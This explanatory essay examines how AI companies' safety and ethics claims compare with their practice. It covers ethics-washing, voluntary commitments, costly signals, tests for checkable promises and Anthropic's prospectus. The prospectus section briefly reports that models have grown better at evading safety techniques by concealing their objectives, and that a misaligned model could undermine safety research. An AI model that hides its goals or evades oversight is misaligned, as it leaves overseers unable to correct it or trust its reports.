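# AI companies' safety practice compared with their safety and ethics marketing

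## How AI companies and governments came to make safety promises

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety and ethics principles, rules for testing their models and reports on the risks of each new product, and they use the same language in their advertising. For most of the past decade, few laws written for AI required them to act on any of these statements.

Two companies may both state that they deploy AI safely, even if only one holds back products that fail its tests, pays outsiders to look for faults and publishes what they find, while the other does nothing beyond putting the statement on its website. Someone who reads only the statements cannot tell these companies apart, and nobody outside the companies can observe their intentions directly. Judging whether a company means what it says therefore requires other evidence.

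Critics use "ethics-washing" to mean signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. The word follows "greenwashing", the older charge that a company advertises more care for the environment than it takes. The usual example, also used in *Beware safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saves the hotel laundry costs. Safetywashing is the same mismatch in claims about safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the tests that researchers use to measure AI safety, focuses on one form of it, presenting ordinary gains in a model's abilities as safety progress. AI-washing, by contrast, means making false or exaggerated claims about whether or how a product uses AI. A firm that sells "AI-powered" bookkeeping but has clerks do the work is AI-washing, whether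 or not the product is safe.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks only in 2023. A few years earlier, companies and governments had talked about AI mostly in terms of growth.

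### Growth first, then principles

In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI that listed many ways the technology could raise economic growth and welfare, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Canada launched the first fully funded national AI strategy in March 2017. That July China's State Council set goals of leading the field by 2030 and building a domestic AI industry worth ¥1 trillion, then about US$148 billion, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Governments Are Preparing for Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

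By November 2018 there were 18 government AI strategies. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, ranked eight policy areas by how much money and attention each government gave them. Industrial use of AI came first in eight countries and scientific research in seven. The areas included ethical standards, but only five strategies touched on all eight areas, and social inclusion came last overall.

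Ethical language has since become nearly universal in national AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found 95 strategies published by the end of 2025 and analysed 74 of them. Support for research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, so a commitment to ethical use does little to distinguish one government from another. The strategies diverge on human-rights goals and on giving the public a part in decisions, where an ethical commitment would start to impose constraints. Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments that adopt the language without following through risk losing public trust. This warning is an inference, because their method codes what strategies contain and cannot measure what ministries then did.

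Technology companies began to emphasize ethics later, under pressure. Green (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, contrasts the early 2010s, when Facebook's motto was "move fast and break things", with the "techlash" that followed a run of scandals. In 2016 journalists showed that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Many people in the industry concluded that engineers had paid too little attention to ethics, and companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM responded by publishing ethics principles. Several firms also set up ethics boards, though Green notes that these boards lacked the authority to veto a project.

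In the best-known count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and justice or fairness in 68. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy each appear in more than half, but no principle appears in all of them. There was less agreement about what each principle required. On transparency, for instance, most proposals for audits, which let someone else check, came from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. Private companies mostly proposed technical solutions, which they could build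 and run themselves. Two organisations could therefore both promise transparency but disagree about whether to allow outside checks.

### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of 52 members of the expert group that the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". After the Commission published the guidelines in April 2019, he accused industry of ethics-washing, by which he meant that companies encourage a long ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent legislation.

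His evidence was what had happened to the "red lines". Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed the group to drop the term. The final version of the guidelines, which were not binding, contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh. Of the group's 52 members, 26 came from companies or their lobbying associations and four were experts in ethics.

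Metzinger is both angrier and more generous in his own article on the affair, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, than the short versions suggest. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

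Metzinger was on the losing side of the negotiation he describes, but Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, supported his account. The head of Digitaleurope, the lobbying association whose influence Pachl described, declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Industry was not responsible for every cut. A passage on the long-term risks of very advanced AI was reduced to a footnote after two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Part of Metzinger's list eventually became law in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. The Act came about five years after the guidelines, so if companies meant the guidelines to prevent legislation rather than delay it, they failed.

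The charge spread beyond Brussels. In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies had paid for research and conferences on "ethical AI" to help them avoid legally enforceable restrictions. According to Green, some researchers replied that his argument left out the scholars and activists who had used the same language to expose and resist harmful technology.

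### From ethics to safety

OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a research organisation, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success led firms around the world to put billions of dollars into their own models, in what The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) calls a gold rush. Critics and governments warned of faked videos and manipulated elections, and many called for international standards.

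*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the language in OpenAI's public texts, found that the word "safety" was rare between 2016 and 2018. In 2019 it appeared largely in connection with Safety Gym, a software tool for researchers. Its use rose five-fold in 2023 and 2024, now in phrases such as "safety risk" and "safety security committee". Over the same years, "policy" went from meaning the rule by which a program in training chooses its actions to meaning policy in the governmental sense. The study concludes that "safety" in these texts signals compliance, governance and evaluation more than ethics. One company's word counts can't represent the whole industry, but they fit the demand at the time for companies to offer something governments could inspect.

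In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary pledges to the White House on testing, security and disclosure. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. On 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration.

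*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. It placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of such models but set no rules. The practical effect on companies came from separate British efforts. Before the summit, officials had encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies, as a minister later told the UK Parliament, and Britain also launched a state AI Safety Institute to test models.

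The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced promises specific enough to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and explain how the company would check whether a model had reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

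Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. No outside body rules on whether a company has broken the commitments. Even so, the commitments can be checked, unlike most of the principles of 2016 to 2019, such as being "socially beneficial". Anyone can establish whether a company published a framework by February 2025, whether the framework contains thresholds, and what the company did when a model came near one.

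### Governments pull in several directions

The February 2025 summit in France had a new name, the AI Action Summit. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, treats the summit as the point when global consensus shifted from safety to action and innovation.

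The change at the Paris summit was partly one of emphasis, since the Bletchley signatories had already endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Binding rules were also on their way in some US states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later in 2025, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on work by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such commitments, Gallagher criticizes this design for giving legal weight to documents that the companies write themselves and leaving the companies to verify their own compliance. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

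The European Union went further towards enforcement. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

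The Trump administration, which had gone to Paris in February 2025 to talk about AI's opportunities, partly returned to seeking safety commitments in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, finds that it works much like one in practice. On 29 September, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies have agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors.

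### Why companies make the promises

A company selling AI can use safety claims to appeal to several audiences, most obviously customers. Green quotes a LinkedIn software engineer who defended work on algorithmic fairness by arguing that a biased product would serve only one population and so limit the growth of the user base.

Recruits and staff matter because skilled researchers can work elsewhere and sometimes object to a company's projects. Google withdrew from a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage after its employees protested. *Beware safety washing* warns that misleading claims may lead people to take jobs at companies whose work they would otherwise think harmful. Investors also have reason to care, since Alphabet and Microsoft have both warned in securities filings that products people judge unethical could damage the companies' reputations and finances.

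An ethnographic study of Silicon Valley that Green cites found that people at industry events on ethics routinely described ethics as the self-regulation needed to stave off government regulation. People in the industry were therefore describing the same motive that Metzinger complained about. Bletchley complicates this explanation a little, because a government had asked for the promises made there.

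Some people in these companies also believe what they say. OpenAI's founders said their aim was to reduce a threat to human existence, when the company had no chatbot to sell. But Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024, in a point Gallagher takes up, that a developer needs investors and suppliers of computing power for training runs that cost billions of dollars, and that these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. If so, a sincere company would face much the same pressure to drop an expensive promise as a cynical one.

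These motives can coexist in one company, and even in one person. One of the people behind the Ethical OS toolkit, a set of checklists for technology developers, told an interviewer that the aim was a tool "good for the world and good for your longer-term bottom line". A commercial motive is therefore weak evidence against a safety claim. The company's actions are better evidence, because the hotel's towel card saves water whatever the manager's motive, and a well-meant promise protects no one if nobody carries it out.

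In the comments on *Beware safety washing*, one reader pointed out that safety washing is harder to identify than greenwashing, because outsiders can look up a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The essay had given the example of companies that say "safety" when they mean making a chatbot unbiased and polite. The reader considered that work a real part of safety, and feared that critics would apply the label to anyone whose approach they disliked. The author acknowledged the risk but doubted that people understand climate policy or humane farming as well as the comparison implied.

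## Tests for telling safety practice from safety marketing

An outsider who judges a company by its actions rather than its motives must still decide which actions count as evidence of safety practice. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in international security have proposed answers.

### Signals and behaviour

In 2025 Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, who study technology policy, reviewed how scholars use the term "ethics-washing". In April 2024 the academic database Web of Science held only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 of these defined it. The definitions all describe a company that signals a commitment to ethics but fails to match it in some other respect. Some writers locate the mismatch in the company's intentions, such as wanting good publicity or hoping to hold off regulation. Others locate it in the company's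 behaviour, such as exaggerating or failing to follow its own principles.

Biddle and colleagues choose the behavioural version because outsiders can observe behaviour, though they don't deny that intentions matter. On their account, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics-washing. They judge a company against its own stated commitments, so people who disagree about ethics can still agree that it has broken them. A drawback is that a company that promises little is hard to fault by this standard. Biddle and colleagues also don't specify how large a mismatch must be to count as ethics-washing. This often decides real cases, since few companies that advertise their ethics do nothing at all.

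Other definitions would sort companies differently. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) describes companies that create an impression of ethical AI without substantive ethical theory, argument or application, or without involving ethicists. Hiring a philosopher would help clear a company under that definition, but under the behavioural standard the hire is only another signal until it changes what the company builds or sells.

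Peter Seele and Mario Schultz had earlier adopted a broader term coined by other researchers, "machinewashing", and defined it as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI. A company can mislead through words, images, omissions or the algorithm itself, and the term also covers symbolic acts and covert lobbying against stricter rules. Because a strategy is deliberate, a critic who uses the word is also claiming that the company intended to mislead.

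Seele and Schultz give several reasons why misleading claims are harder to catch in AI than in environmental marketing. An oil spill is easier to see than a loss of privacy. A company can also change an AI product with a software update, so the version an outsider tested last month may no longer be on sale. They also noted a shortage of watchdog organisations, although groups such as the Midas Project have since begun to track AI companies' promises.

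### Whether a safety team has power

Companies often point to an ethics board or a safety team as evidence that they take ethics or safety seriously. Vaintrob's essay *Beware safety washing* describes one possible tactic, in which a company starts a safety team and features it in the press but gives it little power. Biddle and colleagues define power as the ability to make others do something they would not otherwise do. To test whether a board or team has it, they borrow three conditions from a 1971 theory of organisations, all of which must be met to some degree.

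The office must cope with uncertainty for the rest of the company. AI developers cannot be sure how users will treat a product or how regulators will respond, and an office that influences what the company builds and releases is managing that risk. The office must also be hard to replace, for instance because its members understand both ethics and the technology and can work with engineers. Finally, its work must be central, meaning that it connects with the work of other departments and that the company's main business would suffer quickly if it stopped. The authors cite the council that Google dissolved in 2019, nine days after announcing it, as an example of an office that lacked this kind of power.

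Several of the questions they suggest are easy to put to a company, such as whether a project must get the office's approval before it goes ahead, whether the office can refuse, and whether it has ever done so. They add that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer questions about them, so a failure to answer is evidence of ethics-washing, though not proof.

The rule is less reliable when a company does answer. Biddle and colleagues would treat information that supports favourable answers as good reason to believe the office is real. But the company chooses which documents to show, and a large communications department can produce thoughtful replies whatever the safety team does. A known case of the office delaying a product is harder to invent.

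Even a powerful office can be part of ethics-washing. It may be too small to monitor a very large company, or managers may skip its reviews whenever a deadline is close. It may also use its power to hide misconduct. Biddle and colleagues also doubt that many companies will keep a powerful office for long. They expect one to last only under pressure from customers, governments or people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and specialist staff. So an office that had a veto two years ago may no longer have it.

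### What a promise costs

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive for a company that did not mean it. The reasoning goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to job applicants in 1973. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, explains that a signal can inform an audience because it costs some senders more than others.

In an invented example, two companies are each considering a pledge to release no model that fails a set of safety tests. Either company would gain 10 units of benefit from making the pledge, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A company with mature safeguards would lose 4 units by keeping it, since its models would mostly pass anyway. A company without them would lose 15 because it would have to delay products and hire people.

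| What happens to the pledge | Company with mature safeguards | Company without them |
|---|---|---|
| It binds, so the company must keep it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| The company makes it, then drops it at a cost of 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| The company makes it, then drops it at a cost of 11 | 10 − 11 = −1 | 10 − 11 = −1 |

If the pledge is binding, only the company with mature safeguards gains by making it, so outsiders can infer from the pledge that the safeguards exist. If either company can drop the pledge and lose only 1, both make it, and outsiders can learn nothing from it. The company with mature safeguards then also has a reason to drop the pledge, because it earns 9 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it.

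If the penalty for abandoning the pledge is between 4 and 10, the careful company keeps its word, while the company without safeguards still makes the pledge and later abandons it. Outsiders then learn something only by waiting to see whether the pledge is kept. Above 10, the company without safeguards does better to stay silent. Secrecy raises this threshold. If outsiders have only an even chance of discovering a breach, the penalty has to exceed 20 to have the same effect.

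The example assumes that the audience keeps rewarding a pledge that everyone makes, but real audiences can learn to discount it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes online freelance platforms that let workers state, at no cost, how many hours they had free. The indicator was useful at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 or more hours a week regardless of how busy they were. Those who claimed full availability were barely more likely to accept an invitation than those who did not.

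Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They describe four kinds of costly signal, a division that Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, trace to the political scientist Kai Quek:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that will cost the sender something if it backs down.
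- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when an organisation builds facilities for testing and evaluation.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with continuing checks on an AI system.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can offset them over time depending on what it does. An example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

In the invented example, tying hands raises the cost of dropping the pledge. Suppose instead that the signal is a sunk cost, and each company must first spend 5 on a testing laboratory. The company without safeguards can still make the pledge, drop it at a cost of 1 and come out 4 ahead. A large safety budget therefore doesn't prove sincerity on its own, because spending separates the companies only if it costs the insincere one more or brings it less in return. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner add that companies may judge costs differently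 from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

Patell and Guest write about governments that want to reassure rivals, but two weaknesses they identify in promises also apply to companies. First, the gain from breaking a promise can grow. A penalty of 11 looks sufficient today, but a company will readily accept it if keeping the promise later means giving up a product worth 50. Second, intentions change, because the people who made the promise leave or come to want something else. Even an honest promise can fail in either way, so Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make the unwanted act difficult or impossible. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be giving an outside body the final say on a release.

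### Commitments that outsiders can check

Wagner (2018) complained in *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?* that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He had watched a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly tell a conference panel how ethically the company acted. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis, and blamed the British government.

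Wagner set six minimum criteria for what he calls a "thick" approach to ethics or human rights in technology:

1. All relevant stakeholders take part, early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
3. Decision-making is transparent about why decisions were taken.
4. There is a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others.
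5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights.
6. A clear statement explains how the commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

He judged that neither DeepMind's efforts nor the European Commission's plans for AI ethics guidelines addressed many of these points. But the criteria mostly concern procedure. A company could consult widely, publish its reasons and still release a dangerous product, because the criteria don't require that anyone have the power to block the release.

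In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue that AI developers should make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. They draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical norms around it, and the manufacturer's publicity about safety adds little. Brundage and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, so part of the case for checking AI developers' claims came from inside a developer.

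The wording of a promise determines how much anyone can check. In 2023, companies told the White House that they would commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could say it had done. To score that pledge, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to narrow it to whether the company empowers a trust and safety team that it explicitly mentions. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a more exact form, the "if-then commitment", under which certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and the developer will delay the model if necessary until they are. An outsider can say what would count as breaking such a promise.

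Precise wording is of little use without evidence, and Brundage and colleagues propose ten ways to provide it. Some involve institutions, such as third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Others involve software, such as audit trails that record what happened in safety-critical systems. For hardware, they suggest, for example, that a laboratory measure in detail how much computing power one project used, which could help outsiders judge a promise to devote computing power to safety. They acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not remove the need for government oversight.

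### Eight tests

None of these works gives a complete procedure for judging an AI company. The eight tests below combine ideas from them, and the table lists the sources for each.

| Test | What to look for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific enough to be false? | A stated condition, action or date that would show a breach | Brundage and colleagues; Carnegie Endowment |
| Can someone stop a release? | A named person or body with a veto, and a case in which they used it | Biddle and colleagues |
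| Are resources committed? | Staff, money and computing power in proportion to the promise | Biddle and colleagues; sunk and installment costs in CSET |
| Has the company borne a cost? | Lost revenue or a delay that it would otherwise have avoided | CSET |
| Who can change the promise? | A revision procedure that the people the promise restrains do not control alone | Synthesis, from Wagner on stable standards and Patell and Guest on changing intentions |
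| Does the measurement track safety? | Scores that do not rise merely because the model is more capable | *Safetywashing*, the study of safety benchmarks |
| Can outsiders check? | Access for people whom the company does not control, and freedom to publish | Wagner; Brundage and colleagues |
| Does a breach have consequences? | A penalty larger than the gain from breaking the promise | Synthesis, from tying hands in CSET and the invented example |

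A company can pass some of these tests and fail others, and counting the passes would be misleading because each failure weakens a promise in a different way. For example, one promise may be precise but easy for the chief executive to cancel overnight, while another may be enforceable by a regulator but vague.

Some tests may have no answer yet. A company whose models have never come close to a dangerous capability has had no occasion to hold one back, so the lack of any sacrifice is weak evidence about its safety practice. Apparent sacrifices are also hard to interpret. A company that delays a product for safety may also have been short of computing power, or may have wanted the attention that a delay attracts. Judging whether a promise made a difference requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the promise, which outsiders usually have to estimate.

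### Objections to the charge of washing

Bietti (2019) warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that critics of corporate ethics were starting to dismiss ethics altogether. In the version she published in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she describes three mistakes behind what she calls "ethics bashing". Critics confuse moral philosophy with self-interested politics or set it against law and justice; they treat it as a formal method that is flawed because companies can misuse it; or they reject it as an ivory-tower exercise. Bietti replies that writing and interpreting laws involves moral judgement, and that critics who call a company's conduct wrong are doing ethics themselves.

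Bietti thinks the companies' ethics work is by and large wrong, in part because a company that pays for moral inquiry and controls it will direct it towards its own benefit. Her discussion of Facebook's Oversight Board, whose outside experts rule on disputed posts, shows a gap in the eight tests. Such a board could do well on outside scrutiny, but Bietti argues that it probably serves Facebook more than its users, because it helps keep courts and legislators away and draws attention from the algorithms that determine what people see. The tests would count a narrow promise as kept even if the larger danger lay elsewhere, so it is also necessary to ask what the promise leaves out.

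Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also dislikes ethics-washing, which he compares to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, a comment published in March 2026, he adds that blaming AI can be a way for people to flatter themselves. He recalls a notice on a railway station till that told staff to smile when giving change. He suggests that a society that orders its workers to smile should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He criticizes consumers as well as producers.

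His point applies to safety as well, since customers who reward the fastest release help create the pressure on companies. Critics therefore have a reason to be less self-righteous, but each company is still responsible for keeping its promises, and whether a particular company did so is a separate question.

A harder problem is that companies sometimes have good reasons to change a promise. A test may measure the wrong thing, or a new safeguard may work better than the one the company named. The Carnegie primer forecasts fast and unpredictable changes in AI capabilities, and the commitments companies signed in Seoul allow them to change course if they publicly explain why.

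The invented example suggests that a pledge with no exit would discourage careful companies. Suppose the company with mature safeguards faces a one-in-five chance that keeping the pledge will cost 40 instead of 4. Its expected cost is 11.2, more than the benefit of 10, so it would refuse to sign. If it could leave at a cost of 11, its expected cost would fall to 5.4 and it would sign, while the company without safeguards would still stay away. In this example, an expensive exit works better than a cheap one or none.

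A revision alone is therefore not evidence of safety washing. It is easier to defend if the company had said beforehand how it would make changes, gave reasons that outsiders can assess, and replaced the old rule with something comparably protective. A company that drops a rule just before it would delay a product has more to explain, even if its reasons are good.

A promise made for publicity can still do some good. Biddle and colleagues accept that even if an ethics office only puts up flyers about social responsibility, a researcher who reads one might think of a harm they would otherwise have missed. They also argue that outsiders who investigate a company's ethical claims put pressure on it to live up to them, and that this pressure can give the ethics office an importance it previously lacked inside the company. Staff can quote the published principles to their managers, and journalists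 can ask about them.

Vaintrob's essay describes the opposite effect. A company that wins public approval merely by calling its product safe has less reason to make it safe, and the public may relax when it should not. Both effects are plausible, and the same promise could have one at first and the other later. In the terms of *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, ethics can begin as a "reputational asset" and later become a "binding constraint" if employees, customers or regulators insist on it.

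## What companies tell the public and what they tell investors

A company's online statements are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect. Two groups of researchers have read many of these statements to see what AI companies mean by words like "ethics" and "safety". Outsiders can also compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them.

### The words OpenAI uses

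*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the case study of OpenAI's language, covers texts from December 2015 to July 2025. Three researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website and searched 180 of its longer publications for any form of the word "ethics". They counted key terms by computer, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, then read the texts that mention ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

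Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, mention ethics. Eleven of the 16 use the word once, and none uses it more than three times. It appears most often in an announcement about a new chief compliance officer, Scott Schools, but only because it was in his old job title at Uber. Most of the other uses are stock phrases such as "ethical standards". By July 2025 OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

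| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| safe, safely, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

These are raw totals, so part of the rise may be due to OpenAI publishing more after it released ChatGPT. More publishing can't explain all of it, because mentions of "alignment" (making AI systems do what people intend) fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024, while mentions of safety grew more than tenfold. The researchers examined the senses of "responsible" less closely than those of "ethics" and "safety".

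OpenAI mentions ethics more often in its longer publications, in 31 of 180. Outside researchers co-wrote two of the three that use the word most, including *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which uses it 12 times. OpenAI's staff seem to use the word when they write for academics and mostly leave it out when they address the public.

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity. It left the word out of its return for 2024, even though its website used "safe" and its variants most that year. Neither the deletion nor the website's 687 mentions in itself changed OpenAI's safeguards.

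The Illinois researchers say they found "significant ethics washing". Their evidence doesn't establish that under Biddle and colleagues' behavioural definition, because a company that hardly ever mentions ethics isn't sending much of a signal about it, and word counts don't measure conduct. The figures are better evidence that safety has become the claim to check. The researchers call for further work comparing companies' statements with their technical practice.

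### Shared responsibility, vague accountability

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read fewer texts but covered three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "harm", and took the top 25 results from each. The 75 documents were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. They labelled passages by topic, then by rhetorical technique, and compared the results across the companies. They looked at what the texts contain, what they leave out and whom they present as an authority.

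They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility shared by many people. The companies promise tests and committees, Google publishes rules for its users, and all three call on governments to play a part. The companies are vague about accountability, meaning who must explain a harm and bear its consequences. When they discuss it, they tend to ask governments for restraint. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, which "might place unfair blame", and Anthropic asked for regulation that is "as surgical as possible".

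The companies also present safety as work that never ends. OpenAI writes that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases products gradually and learns from how people use them. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but it makes the safety claim hard to test because the company can treat a failure after release as part of the learning process. Anthropic compares its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft, but regulators in those industries can shut down plants and ground aircraft.

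De and colleagues describe their reading as interpretive, and another team might label the same passages differently. They excluded marketing pages, and they dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers, so the study shows little about how companies use safety to sell their products. Like the OpenAI study, it has no information on what happened inside the companies.

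### Anthropic's website and its prospectus

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls itself "an AI safety and research company" and says its products "put safety at the frontier". On 26 October 2026, it filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A company must file this document, which contains its prospectus, before it first sells shares to the public. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $58 billion to $64 billion.

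Some of Anthropic's prospectus reads much like its website. In a letter to shareholders, the founders write that they started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages on what Claude may do for medicine, including possible cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. When Anthropic raises the danger of biological weapons in the prospectus, it mentions its "strict guardrails" in the next sentence.

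The section on risks is much darker. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company also tells investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

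Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the figure as 93 pages out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, a rival. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of how frightened a company is, since the second-longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that is not known as a threat to humanity.

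### How lawyers write about risk

The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement about something important, or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. The company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was innocent. Investors can also sue its directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sell the shares. A slogan on a website carries much less legal risk, although consumer-protection law can apply to it.

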